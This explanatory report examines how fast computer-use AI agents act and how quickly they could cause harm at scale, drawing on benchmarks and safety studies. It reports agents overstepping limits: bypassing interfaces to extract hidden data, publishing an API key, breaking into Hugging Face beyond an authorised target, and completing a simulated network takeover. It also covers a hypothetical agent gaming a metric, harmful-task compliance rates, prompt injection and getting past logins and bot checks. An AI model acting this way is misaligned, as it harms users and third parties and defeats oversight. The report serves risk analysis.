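# AI agents that operate computers at machine speed, and how fast they could cause harm at scale

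## What computer-use agents are and how the speed of harm is measured

A computer-use agent is an AI model that receives a goal and operates software through an interface without a person choosing each step. An interface is any channel through which software takes instructions, such as a graphical screen with buttons and menus, a command line where the user types text commands, or an API, which lets other programs use the software. Someone might ask an agent to book a train or copy figures from invoices into a spreadsheet, then leave it alone until it finishes. OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) describes an early commercial version that operated a web browser with a virtual mouse and keyboard.

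Researchers define computer-use agents slightly differently. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use*, a 2026 review of 87 agents by Sager, Meyer and colleagues, excludes chatbots that only advise a person what to do. It includes agents that write code if a computer then runs the code to work the interface, but excludes agents for programming. *OS Agents* (Hu, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) describes much the same systems by their environment (a desktop, a phone or the web) and by what an agent can observe and do there. A wider definition that includes programming agents is more useful for questions about harm, because a programming agent on a command line can delete the same files as an agent with a mouse.

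### The action loop

An agent observes the computer, decides what to do, acts, and observes again. This cycle is called the action loop, and one pass through it is a step. Suppose a resident asks an agent to renew a parking permit on a city's website. A control program takes a screenshot of the browser and sends it to the model with the resident's instruction. The model finds the empty box for the registration number and outputs a click at that point on the screen. The control program carries out the click and takes a new screenshot, which shows a cursor in the box. In the next step the agent types the number, and then it opens the list of parking zones. If it later enters the date with the day and month reversed and the site displays a red warning, the warning appears in the next screenshot and the agent corrects the date. After about a dozen steps, it submits the form.

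Sager and colleagues write the loop in the notation of decision theory:

*a*ₜ ~ π( · | *o*ₜ, *i*, *h*ₜ)

Here *i* is the user's instruction, *o*ₜ is what the agent observes at step *t*, and *h*ₜ is the history of earlier observations and actions. The policy π gives each possible action a probability, and the agent draws its next action *a*ₜ from those probabilities. The same instruction can therefore lead to different actions on different runs.

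An agent never sees the full state of the computer. A screenshot shows the window in front while other programs run behind it, and Sager and colleagues found that most research systems take a screenshot only after their own actions, assuming nothing else changes in between. Some errors also leave almost no trace on the screen. *OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a test of agents on 33 desktop applications, mentions an agent that types two entries into one spreadsheet cell instead of two neighbouring cells. Of 120 finished tasks in the same paper, a program that read the application's internal state agreed with human judges on 113, and a language model that read the agent's log and screenshots agreed on 95. So an overseer who sees only what the agent sees can miss damage that has already happened.

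The loop can run without a person, but OpenAI trained its agent to ask for confirmation before it placed an order or sent an email, and required the user to watch while it worked on sensitive sites. Users can ask an agent not to pause for confirmation. One test task on the same page includes the instruction "I won't be watching so please don't ask for confirmation". Without pauses, an agent may act at machine speed, meaning faster than a person can follow and interrupt.

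### Screen, command line and API

*API Agents vs. GUI Agents* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways an agent can add a one-hour meeting to an online calendar. Through the API, the agent sends a single call with the title, date and time. Through the graphical user interface (GUI), it opens the calendar, finds the day, fills in several fields and clicks to save. The API call is quicker and less prone to error, but it works only if the calendar's developers have exposed that function, and many developers expose few functions or none.

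Almost every program that people use has a graphical screen, so an agent that can read a screen can operate even an old accounting package or a proprietary database that no one prepared for automation. But a click is more ambiguous than an API call, which specifies exactly what it requests. The effect of a click depends on which window is active, whether a pop-up has just appeared and where the button is. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes this as a trade-off between explicit meaning and coverage.

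The command line lies between the two. It gives an agent direct access to files and system settings and lets it process a thousand files with one instruction, but many programs offer no useful text commands. Wei and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 343 tasks that suited both the command line and the screen. It averaged 141 seconds per task on the command line and 622 seconds through the screen, with success rates of 67.2% and 73.0% respectively.

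Results from other comparisons differ on which interface works better, and the choice of tasks seems to explain much of the difference. *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026) used 45 phone tasks picked to favour the command line, and all three command-line agents beat all three screen agents in roughly half the steps. *GUI vs. CLI* (2026) used 440 tasks across many kinds of work, and GPT-5.4 using the screen beat the stronger GPT-5.5 using a command line with ready-made skills. Aggarwal and Welleck (2026), in *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists*, kept the model and the underlying operations the same and found the screen and the API within four points of each other on four sets of navigation and image tasks. For capable agents, the interface may come to affect speed more than success.

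Agents can also combine typed commands and clicks within a single task. The *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026), written by the agent's developers, describes one that does this, for instance by processing data on the command line and then checking the result on the screen. An estimate that assumes such an agent only clicks will understate its speed.

Oversight differs between the channels as well. Zhang and colleagues point out that a user can watch each click of a screen agent, while API calls usually run out of sight. But whoever runs an API can require separate permission for each function and cap calls per hour. Such controls are harder to impose on a mouse and keyboard, and a screen agent may trigger a deletion by accident.

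### Misaligned agents and malicious operators

Harm from an agent can originate with the agent itself or with the people using it. A misaligned agent pursues something its developer and user did not intend. A malicious operator is a person or group that deliberately uses agents to do harm, and the agent may be doing what its user wants. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by over 100 independent experts, similarly distinguishes malicious use from malfunctions. Its definition of "misaligned" is broader and includes goals that conflict with the intentions of society at large. Under that definition, an agent that faithfully serves a fraudster could also count as misaligned, so the two categories would overlap.

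An agent that makes an ordinary mistake, such as ordering the wrong size of shoe, is still trying to do what the user asked. This differs from competently pursuing the wrong goal, as when an agent learns to close customer complaints by approving every claim because closed complaints count as success. The two can look alike from the outside for some time, and the methods for estimating damage apply to both.

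Prompt injection is a mixed case, in which an outsider hides instructions in a web page or document and the agent follows them instead of its user's. OpenAI classifies prompt injections as model mistakes, while the *International AI Safety Report 2026* classifies them as deliberate attacks. Because the attacker supplies the purpose, it makes sense to treat the attacker as a malicious operator using someone else's agent.

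An agent can give a malicious operator uplift, which is the difference a tool makes to what an actor can do, compared with the same actor without it. A novice may gain a new ability, while an expert group may learn nothing new but still gain a great deal because it no longer has to recruit, pay and trust a hundred assistants. Much of the expert group's uplift comes from the speed and number of agents. Refusals by the model partly limit uplift, but *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites studies in which models often complied with harmful requests more readily as agents than as chatbots.

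Speed and number also matter with a misaligned agent because nobody planned the harm, so people may not be looking for it, and the agent keeps acting until someone notices. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that agents' autonomy makes it harder for people to intervene before a failure does damage. Human clerks rarely all make the same error at the same time, but agents with the same underlying model might. The report also raises this risk, although it found little evidence of it so far from systems in actual use.

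### Three durations

In discussions of AI risk, "fast" refers to three different lengths of time, and people often treat evidence about one as evidence about another.

Capability growth is how quickly AI becomes able to do more. In January 2025, OpenAI's agent completed 38.1% of the tasks in OSWorld, a standard test of computer use on which people scored 72.4%. By May 2026, GPT-5.4 had scored 75.0% on a revised version of the test, according to Wei and colleagues, though it fully completed 68.3% of their own 1,000 tasks. The length of task that agents can carry out alone has doubled every seven months on average since 2019, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which covers evidence up to December 2025. In January 2026, METR, the research organisation behind that measurement, reported a considerably shorter doubling time for the period since 2024.

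Adoption is the pace at which people put the technology to use. A model may be able to run a company's payments years before any company lets it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the share of US workers who use general-purpose AI of any kind rose from 30% in December 2024 to 46% by mid-2025. The report also lists cost, organisational habits and the work of connecting AI to existing systems as factors that could slow adoption. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes rapid growth in the power and number of agents.

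Here, "the speed of harm" means execution time, the time from the first harmful action to the completed harm. It can range from seconds to months, and the other two durations do not determine it. An agent with permission to empty a shared folder can do so within a minute, whether its developers took one year or ten to build it. Accidents could therefore be very quick even if AI progress is slow, and rapid progress could still bring harms that take a long time to complete, such as a fraud that depends on winning a victim's trust.

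People can prevent the full harm only if detection time and containment time together are shorter than execution time. Detection time lasts until someone notices the harmful activity, and containment time is the further time until someone stops it. If an agent needs six hours to copy a customer database, and the database's owner needs four hours to notice and one more to shut the agent off, part of the database is never copied. If the agent needs only twenty minutes, it copies the whole database before the owner notices.

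### Harm before containment

A simple product shows how speed, number and delay combine:

**harm before containment = number of agents × actions per agent per hour × share of actions that do damage × damage per such action × hours until stopped**

It is an aid to thought, not a law. An invented shop that lets agents decide on refunds can illustrate the factors.

- *Number of agents.* The shop runs twenty copies of one model. If they share a fault, it does twenty times the damage that it would do in a single copy.
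- *Actions per hour.* Each agent decides sixty claims an hour, where a clerk might manage ten.
- *Share of actions that do damage.* The agents approve one claim in a hundred that the shop's rules exclude, and handle the rest correctly.
- *Damage per such action.* A wrong refund costs the shop £50. Had the agents been issuing mortgages, the same error rate would cost vastly more.
- *Hours until stopped.* The fault begins at ten in the evening, the manager sees it at seven and needs an hour to switch the agents off. Detection and containment together take ten hours.

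The shop loses £6,000. Because the factors multiply, one agent that works twenty times as fast does as much damage as twenty agents at the ordinary pace, and a tenfold gain in speed cancels a tenfold drop in the error rate. Capability growth and adoption affect the total only by changing these factors. Better models may act faster or make fewer errors, and wider use raises the number of agents.

Multiplying an agent's actions per hour by the share that are harmful requires a definition of an action. Aggarwal and Welleck let their agent send up to 16 mouse or keyboard inputs before the next screenshot, so a count of steps and a count of inputs could differ sixteenfold. Adding a calendar entry takes one API call or perhaps eight clicks, and only the last click changes anything. Counting clicks therefore gives more actions per hour but a smaller harmful share, and the result stays the same as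 long as both figures use the same unit. Multiplying a rate in clicks by a share of completed tasks gives the wrong result.

The factors also affect one another. Twenty agents that go wrong together may set off an alarm that one would not, which reduces the hours until they are stopped. An agent that does damage only once in ten thousand actions may go unnoticed for weeks. The assumption that one factor can double while the rest stay constant is therefore often doubtful.

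The product gives the wrong answer in three situations. The first is when harm compounds because each compromised system gives the agents a way into others. The number of agents or the damage per action then rises during the incident, and figures from the first hour understate the total. The second is when harm saturates, which makes the product too high. A shop with 5,000 customer records, for example, cannot lose 50,000. The third is when a single action causes most of the damage. An agent may take two hundred harmless steps and then publish a confidential file or wipe the only copy of an archive. An average damage per action describes such a case badly, and a quicker shutdown afterwards does not undo the harm. A check before that step would help, such as the confirmation that OpenAI's agent requested before it sent an email.

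## What an agent can reach through a computer's interface

How much damage an agent can do with one action depends on which programs it can operate and which accounts and files it can reach through them. Whether it does that damage depends on its skill, whether it refuses harmful work, and which security controls block it.

### One agent for many programs

For decades, offices have automated software with scripts, which are fixed lists of instructions, each written for one program. A script that enters invoices might click a button at a set point on the screen, type an amount and press Enter. If the program's developer moves the button, the script still clicks the old spot, and a programmer has to repair it.

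An agent can start on an unfamiliar program because the designers already labelled it for people. "Save" means much the same in a tax form as in a music editor, and a model that has learned what menus and tick boxes do can use them in software it has never encountered. It also points, clicks, scrolls and types in the same way in every program. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in their survey, *Securing Computer-Use Agents*, that success with these actions depends on precise aim and steady timing. A text command or API call usually carries more direct authority over files and networks, so a single mistake can do more damage.

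OSWorld 2.0, a test that XLANG Lab and its collaborators released in June 2026, illustrates the range of software an agent can try to operate. Its 108 tasks involve 31 imitation websites, including a bank, a visa portal and an insurance claims service, as well as desktop programs for spreadsheets, music notation and engineering models (*OSWORLD 2.0*, 2026). The same model attempts every task without a script written for any of them.

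Working through the interface widens an agent's range of possible targets. A malicious script works only on the software it was written for, while an agent can try whatever software it finds on the computer. But an agent is less reliable than a script that fits its program, because it may not do the same thing every time.

### Inherited authority

An agent usually works inside its user's account and can do whatever the user can do there. Huang, Asch and colleagues call this "ambient authority" in *TClone* (2026). A browser stores cookies, small files that let a website recognise a visitor who has already logged in, so the agent can open the user's email without a password. The computer may also hold SSH keys, which give access to other machines, and API tokens, which let a program act on an online account. A service cannot tell the agent from its user by these credentials alone.

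Suppose a bookkeeper asks an agent to rename thirty receipts. The task needs one folder, but the agent can also open the bookkeeper's email, the shared drive and the payroll website.

Huang and colleagues recorded which files an agent touched and which system calls it used (requests from a program to the operating system, for example to open a file) on tasks from the first OSWorld benchmark. The test computer exposed more than 400 kinds of system call and over 100,000 files. The agent used roughly a quarter of the system calls and touched orders of magnitude fewer files than were available. A person doing the same tasks needed similarly few of both.

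These counts treat every file alike, but most files are of no interest to a thief, while a single file containing an access key may give access to all of a company's servers. The counts are therefore better evidence that agents could work with far narrower permissions than of how much harm agents could do. But narrowing permissions is hard in practice, because users often do not know beforehand which files a task will require.

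An agent that uses a mouse and keyboard can still reach data the user doesn't see. *OSWORLD 2.0* describes 216 runs of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 in which the agents bypassed the visible interface in about 33% of tasks and extracted hidden data from applications in about 14%. One agent uploaded a software project to a code-sharing site, as the user had asked, including a file that contained an API key. The agent had the permission it needed for the upload, but nothing in the task called for publishing the key.

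Huang and colleagues built TClone, a system that lets an agent work in a copy of the user's whole workspace and then brings selected changes back into the original. The user can recover a deleted folder this way but can't recall a sent email, so they argue for a separate check on actions with effects outside the workspace.

### Skill on long tasks

Agents are close to the maximum score on the first OSWorld, whose tasks take a person about two minutes. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results, lists Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% and the best agent system at 90.2% in August 2026, well above the human score.

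The tasks in OSWorld 2.0 take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent has to file an expense claim by reading the company's policy, filling in an old reimbursement website, comparing receipts with emails and bank records, and finding the employee's details in an earlier report. While it works, a new email arrives that changes the claim. Some of the evidence conflicts, and the agent should ask the user about it before submitting.

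Tasks have an average of about 27 checkpoints. Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0* defines full completion as the percentage of tasks in which an agent passes every checkpoint, and the partial score as the average fraction of checkpoints it passes per task. If all checkpoints had equal weight, an agent that missed one of 27 on every task would have a partial score of 96% but a full completion rate of zero.

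At the June release, Claude Opus 4.8 did best, fully completing 20.6% of tasks, with a partial score of 54.8%. GPT-5.5 fully completed 13.0%, with a partial score of 49.5%. The same leading agents score 79–83% on the first OSWorld. Much of the difficulty came from the length of the tasks, and no model in the comparison fully completed one that takes a person more than 163 minutes. The agents could click and write code well enough, but they forgot conditions in the instructions, overlooked messages that arrived midway, guessed when they should have asked, and submitted work without checking it.

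Steel.dev's *OSWorld 2*, which tracks published results, lists higher scores since then. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* also reports that model's partial score.

| Model | Tested by | Full completion | Partial score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | XLANG Lab and collaborators | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Snorkel AI | 31.4% | 68.3% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Meta | 32.0% | 66.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | none listed | 72.6% |
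| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 41.7% | 77.9% |

The rows are only loosely comparable. A new release in August 2026 changed some tasks and their grading, OpenAI used only the tasks that run offline, and Anthropic modified both tasks and grading for its Fable 5.1 run. Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic also tested their own models. Snorkel AI, which helped create the benchmark, did not make the model it tested, so its 31.4% for Claude Opus 5 is probably the most reliable sign of progress. The share of tasks that agents fully complete appears to have risen by about half within months, but agents still get something wrong in most of the long tasks.

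Full completion of a task is a poor guide to harm, because an agent that gives up on an expense claim halfway may already have emailed the bank records to the wrong person. Many harmful acts are also short, closer to the two-minute tasks on which agents now succeed more than four times in five. The low scores on long tasks are reassuring mainly about harms that require many correct steps in a row.

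### A simulated attack on a company network

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, built a practice network called "The Last Ones" to test how far AI models can get through a multi-step cyberattack. The attack takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to complete takeover, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to finish it. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

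In May, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. That is double the earlier version's success rate, but with only ten attempts each, two equally good versions would fairly often differ by that much, so the improvement is uncertain. Either way, an attacker who can try again needs only one success. In April, Mythos Preview had also failed on a practice network with industrial equipment, where it got stuck in the ordinary office systems, but by May it had completed that one too.

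The practice networks were easier to attack than many real ones. They had no active defenders and little defensive software, the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, and AISI gave it network access at the start. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself once it has access, but leaves open whether it could defeat well-defended ones. Real intrusions offer better evidence on whether it could.

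### Willingness to do harm

An agent that can carry out a harmful task may still refuse it. *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces CUAHarm, a set of 104 tasks for measuring how often agents refuse. Half of the tasks involve harm to or through the computer, such as switching off a firewall or stealing credentials. The other 52 are malicious requests of the kind people send to chatbots, such as writing fake news. The agents worked at a command line on an isolated machine, with the system password and a limit of 15 steps. For the computer tasks, a program then checked the machine to see whether the agent had succeeded, for example whether the firewall was off.

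Tian and colleagues tested nine models on 52 computer tasks, using no special wording to get around the models' safety training. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 90% of the tasks and refused 2%. Mistral Large 2 completed 81%, Llama 3.3 70B 65%, Claude 4 Sonnet 54%, and GPT-5 42%, the lowest rate of the nine. Most runs took ten steps or fewer.

The same models did less harm through the graphical screen, where GPT-5 completed 21% of the tasks and Llama 3.3 70B completed 17%. They refused more often there, but they also had trouble using the screen. When told to disable the firewall, some opened a web browser or a word processor by mistake and never got out of it. These mistakes offered some protection in 2025, but they probably offer less now because agents have become much better at using a screen.

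Tian and colleagues also gave the 52 chatbot-style requests to each model twice, once as a chatbot and once as an agent with a command line. Claude 4 Sonnet complied successfully with 4% of them as a chatbot and 21% as an agent, and Llama 3.3 70B with 10% and 44%. The difference suggests that the models had learned to refuse in conversation but only partly applied this to computer work.

In *RiOSWorld* (2025), Yang, Shao and colleagues used a broader notion of risk. In 238 of their 492 tasks, the user asks for something risky. In the other 254, the danger comes from the agent's environment, such as a phishing website or a deceptive pop-up. They tested ten models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A language model reviewed each agent's recorded reasoning and actions to judge whether the agent intended to take the risky step, and a program checked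 whether the agent had completed it. On average, the agents intended the risky step in 84.93% of tasks and completed it in 59.64%.

These percentages do not estimate how often agents go wrong in daily use, because Yang and colleagues favoured tasks that had often triggered the risk in trial runs. They also made some risks easier to trigger because the agents of the time were weak. Their definition includes fairly minor actions, such as clicking on an advertisement. The gap between how often agents intended a risky action and how often they completed it is more informative, because it shows that lack of skill prevented some of the harm.

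*The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) introduces OS-Blind, a set of 300 tasks whose instructions are entirely harmless. For example, a user might ask the agent to forward a document to someone outside the company, and the document turns out to contain passwords. In other tasks, an ordinary errand includes a link to a phishing site. The study counts it as harm if the agent enters personal details there, but not if it only visits the site.

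Claude 4.5 Sonnet caused harm in 73.0% of the tasks, and most of the other systems did so in more than 90%. Claude 4.5 Opus had the lowest rates, causing harm in 54.7% of tasks where the danger was in the environment and 40.4% of tasks where it arose from the agent's own work. A task counts as harmful if the agent causes harm in any of three runs, so the rate for a single run would be lower. When Ding and colleagues rewrote the instructions to be openly malicious, the rate of harm fell substantially. The models considered safety mostly in the first few steps, when nothing looked wrong yet, and rarely afterward.

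The rate for Claude 4.5 Sonnet rose to 92.7% when a planner split each task into pieces for a worker. A worker that receives only the instruction "attach this file" is unlikely to detect the purpose of the whole task.

Training can reduce the problem. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Kang, Yin and colleagues (2026) found that training an agent to complete tasks did not by itself teach it to avoid harm. They then trained a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on examples of ordinary tasks, tasks in which the agent avoids a danger and continues, and refusals. The trained agent completed 54.2% of the tasks in the original OSWorld and avoided harm in 64.3% of OS-Blind tasks, though the second figure includes any tasks where it avoided harm only through incompetence. The refusals accounted for most of the gain in safety, while the examples of avoiding a danger and continuing helped preserve the agent's usefulness.

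OpenAI reports a larger improvement in its own models. It built a test from an incident in which its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, to see whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when a task is hard or impossible. Without the safeguards OpenAI adds to its products, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. This is encouraging, but OpenAI tested its own model in a situation it already knew about, so the result does not show that Astra stays within its limits elsewhere.

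### Obstacles to access

Researchers often test agents in environments without the barriers that protect real services. XLANG Lab hosted its own websites partly because live sites block bots and change their layouts. Ding and colleagues built an imitation of Gmail because Google's login checks make real accounts hard to automate. The scores therefore describe agents that don't have to get past these barriers, and an agent that does may accomplish much less.

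Unfamiliar or shifting layouts look like the weakest of the barriers, though they still cause trouble. Of the OSWorld 2.0 tasks that take a person less than half an hour, only 11.1% were also easy for agents. On one booking site, a pop-up drifts across the page while the model decides where to click, and the click lands where the close button used to be. Faster agents should have this problem less often, because it comes from the delay between screenshot and action. OpenAI estimates, from a simulation of response times, that GPT-6 Astra takes roughly 40 minutes per OSWorld 2.0 task, compared with 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol. An agent that reads a page's underlying data may not need to close the pop-up.

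The effect of bot detection is harder to judge. Yang and colleagues included 33 tasks with a reCAPTCHA, which asks visitors to prove they are human by ticking a box or picking out pictures. On average, the agents tried to pass it in 74.6% of these tasks and succeeded in 37.5%, with individual models' success rates ranging from 21.9% to 70.0%. Those models are now old, and newer ones can presumably solve more of the puzzles. Websites can also check other signs, such as a visitor's network address or the rhythm of the clicks, and limit how many requests they accept. But a shop that wants orders from its customers' agents has a reason to let some bots in. Detection will therefore probably do more to slow large numbers of agents than to stop any particular one.

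A second-factor login requires proof of identity besides the password, such as a code sent to the user's phone. It keeps out an agent that has stolen only the password, but does little against one in a browser where the user has already logged in. A user who wants a task finished may well complete the login for the agent. If the agent can read the inbox where the code arrives, the code adds almost no protection.

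Services can strengthen the barrier by asking users to authenticate again before each sensitive action, as many banks do before a transfer. The most durable version is a physical key that a person has to touch, because an agent cannot press it with a click or command. The person still has to know what they are approving, and someone who touches the key forty times a day may stop reading the screen.

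## How fast one agent can act

Once an agent has logged in, the damage it can do in an hour depends partly on how quickly it completes each step. An agent that operates a computer through its screen usually clicks more slowly than a person, because its model takes seconds to decide on each step. It can still finish some tasks sooner if it needs far fewer steps than a person would.

### Time per step

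Each pass through the action loop takes time for capturing the screen, for inference (the model's work of choosing an action), for carrying out the action and for waiting until the software responds. The time for a whole task is therefore:

**task time = number of steps × average (capture + inference + execution + waiting)**

*cua-speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) timed a click in the control software that comes with the OSWorld test. The click took 0.2 seconds and the screenshot 0.3 seconds. The software also paused for a fixed 2 seconds, which gives a menu time to open before the next screenshot. *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (Su, Shao and colleagues, 2026) found pauses ranging from 0 to 10 seconds across the official agent scripts for the same test.

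Inference usually takes longer than the rest of an agent's step. *PastForward* (2026) breaks down the average step of an agent on a Galaxy S26 Ultra phone. The model needed 2.6 seconds to read its input and 6.0 seconds to write its answer, and the app needed 2.5 seconds to show the result, so inference took 77% of the time.

Suppose a bookkeeper wants to add the year to the names of thirty receipts. A screen agent needs three steps per file, or 90 in total: it selects the file, opens its name for editing and types the year, taking a new screenshot after each action. If inference takes 5 seconds and the rest of the step matches the OSWorld timings, each step takes 7.5 seconds. A command-line agent lists the files, renames them all with one command and checks the result. Working by hand, the bookkeeper performs the same 90 actions as the screen agent, at an assumed 2 seconds each.

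| | Steps | Time per step | Task time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen agent | 90 | 7.5 s | 11 min 15 s |
| Command-line agent | 3 | 6 s | 18 s |
| Person at the screen | 90 | 2 s | 3 min |

The command-line agent is almost forty times as fast as the screen agent, although each of its steps takes nearly as long. A person who knew the right command would be about as fast as the command-line agent.

### Why early agents were slow

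Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang (2026) studied where the time goes in more detail in *OSWorld-Human*, which first appeared in 2025. They ran two leading open-source agents of the time, Agent S2 and GTA1, on 39 of OSWorld's 369 tasks and timed each stage. Agent S2 called GPT-4.1 to plan each step and again to check whether it had worked. GTA1 used another OpenAI model, o3, to generate several plans at once and then pick the best. In both agents, a smaller model converted the plan into a position on the screen.

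Planning and reflection took 76–96% of Agent S2's time, depending on the application, and planning and judging took 91–96% of GTA1's. Screenshots and actions together took about 3% of Agent S2's time and 1% of GTA1's. In one case, an agent needed 12 minutes to double-space two paragraphs, a task the study estimates should take a person with basic computer experience less than 30 seconds.

Steps also became slower as a task went on, with late ones taking up to three times as long as early ones. At each step, the control program sent the model the whole history, so by step 10 the model had to process nine old screenshots as well as the new one. If the first step takes 10 seconds and the fiftieth takes 30, with steady growth in between, fifty steps take about 1,000 seconds, compared with 500 if every step took 10 seconds.

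Developers can reduce this slowdown by storing the model's computation for the unchanged part of the history, or by shortening the history. Aggarwal and colleagues tested a control program for Kimi K3 that keeps the current screenshot and the two before it, and condenses older steps into text. Shortening the history can remove details the agent needs later.

Two computer science students worked out the shortest series of actions for each of the 369 tasks and tried them by hand. Abhyankar and colleagues compared these with published runs of 16 agents and concluded that even the best agents took 2.7 to 4.3 times as many steps as necessary. This range is the best agent's success rate, 41.4%, divided by its efficiency scores of 15.6% and 9.6%. It isn't a direct count of steps, because those scores also fall when an agent wastes steps on tasks it fails. The lower score treats several actions as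 one step if a single screenshot is enough for all of them. The comparison is also with the shortest route, which people don't always find either.

Many of the extra steps came from loops. GTA1 failed to make Bing the default search engine within its limit of 100 steps, and spent 72 of those steps repeating itself. In the worst loop, which lasted 27 minutes, the planning model kept specifying the correct click while the smaller model kept choosing the wrong part of the screen.

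### Measurements from 2026

Agents have become much faster since then. Aggarwal and colleagues tested 56 combinations of model, control program and reasoning effort on the same 50 OSWorld tasks, using identical virtual computers. Reasoning effort is a setting for how much a model thinks before it answers. The table shows four of the combinations that either scored highest for their speed or cost or illustrate the range. The last column shows task time divided by the number of batches, which are groups of actions that the agent sends together.

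| Agent (reasoning effort) | Score | Task time | Batches | Actions | Time per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 (low) | 87.6% | 86 s | 14.0 | 23.8 | 6 s |
| GPT-6 Astra (low) | 90.8% | 90 s | 5.9 | 19.1 | 15 s |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (low) | 91.6% | 127 s | 16.6 | 20.0 | 8 s |
| Kimi K3 (max) | 89.6% | 444 s | 11.7 | 53.6 | 38 s |

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra take almost the same total time, because Astra spends more than twice as long on each batch but needs fewer than half as many.

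The published reference time for people on OSWorld is 112 seconds, so both agents appear slightly faster than a person. The comparison is rough because the human figure comes from the original 369 tasks, while the agents did a sample that leaves out tasks on live public websites. The agents' times are still far below the 12 minutes for line spacing.

Of Astra's 90 seconds, the model and the agent's own processing took 76, and the computer it was operating took 14. Inference therefore still takes most of the time in this setup, but not in every one. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) examined ten agent applications, and in the one that used a graphical desktop, the virtual desktop took over 70% of the time. An agent with a fast model and a slow virtual computer will spend most of its time waiting for the computer.

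Astra averages about 770 actions an hour, or one every 4.7 seconds, which is slower than many people click. But it acts at machine speed in bursts of about three actions, with several seconds of inference between bursts. Someone watching can read the screen during these pauses but has little chance to step in during a burst.

An agent that thinks less can take longer to finish a task if its poorer decisions add extra steps. Gemini 3 Flash Preview took 492 seconds per task and scored 33.6% at low reasoning effort, compared with 268 seconds and 57.6% at medium. At low effort it wrote less but repeated actions that had already failed, such as trying to enter spreadsheet text through key combinations.

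### Several actions per model call

An agent that sends several actions at once needs only one screenshot and one round of inference for all of them. If the bookkeeper's screen agent sent all three actions for a file together, it would need 30 steps and finish in about four minutes.

*OSWORLD 2.0* compared batched and single actions on its long tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 190.5 steps when it took one action per step, and 103 when it could batch several into a step. It did slightly better with batching, though it carried out more than twice as many individual actions. Aggarwal and colleagues also ran GPT-6 Astra both ways, at a higher reasoning effort than in the table. Batching cut its average task time from 183 to 127 seconds, and its score stayed at 91.6%.

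Batching works best when the agent can predict what the screen will look like after each action. Abhyankar and colleagues found that the shortest solutions to spreadsheet tasks averaged 13.2 actions, which could be combined into 4.5 groups. In a web browser, where a click often opens a new page, the average fell only from 5.8 actions to 4.3 groups. Batching did not speed up Kimi K3 at high reasoning effort, which took 358 seconds with batching and 305 seconds without it.

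An agent's choice of method can affect its speed as much as the number of actions per call. In one task, Astra had to clean up a column of film titles. Its slowest run took 97 seconds and entered formulas for successive rows. Its fastest run took 40 seconds to select the whole column, fill it with one formula and save the file.

But an agent doesn't look at the screen during a batch. If the first click opens an unexpected warning, the next two may land on the warning's buttons. A human supervisor who checks the agent only between model calls also gets fewer chances to object.

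### Faster inference and shorter waits

Faster chips, or better software for running a model on the same chips, shorten inference but leave the rest of the step unchanged. If inference takes a share *p* of the task time and becomes *k* times as fast, the whole task speeds up by a factor of:

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*k*)

For GPT-6 Astra on OSWorld, *p* is about 0.85. Inference ten times as fast would cut the task from 90 seconds to about 21 if Astra took the same steps. Even instant inference would leave 14 seconds. For the application that spent 70% of its time on the virtual desktop, instant inference would make the task at most 1.4 times as fast.

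The software used to run a model can make an agent considerably faster. In *GUI-JEPA* (2026), the same phone agent took 507 milliseconds per step with one standard program and 207 with another. Aggarwal and colleagues found that the fastest high-scoring agents were faster mostly because they produced fewer tokens (pieces of words), not because they produced them faster. Kimi K3 at maximum effort produced over six times as many tokens as Astra did at low effort, and scored slightly lower.

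Aggarwal and colleagues found that shortening the pause between an action and the next screenshot made Astra slower overall. One version of their control software returned a screenshot within 2–28 milliseconds of an action, where the usual software takes 2.5–3.5 seconds. The computer's own processing time fell from 12.7 seconds per task to 0.3, but Astra's total time rose from 90 seconds to 99 because the screenshots arrived before the programs had finished responding. After Astra opened a "Save As" window, for example, the first screenshot didn't show the window, and Astra needed another 5.8 seconds to request a second one. This obstacle may be temporary, since a model trained with such fast screenshots might learn to wait a tenth of a second.

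Su and colleagues replaced the fixed pause with a small model that monitors the screen and signals the agent to continue when a page has finished loading. On 100 OSWorld tasks, this cut the time spent on everything except reasoning by 33%, with about the same success rate. Total time fell by a smaller percentage, because the large model still spends time reasoning.

### Models that predict actions directly

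Most agents write out some reasoning and then describe an action in text. A model can instead learn to select a click or key press directly from the screen, without generating any text. *GUI-JEPA* reports about 96 milliseconds per step for such a model. That figure comes from a synthetic speed test, so it doesn't measure how often the model selects the correct action.

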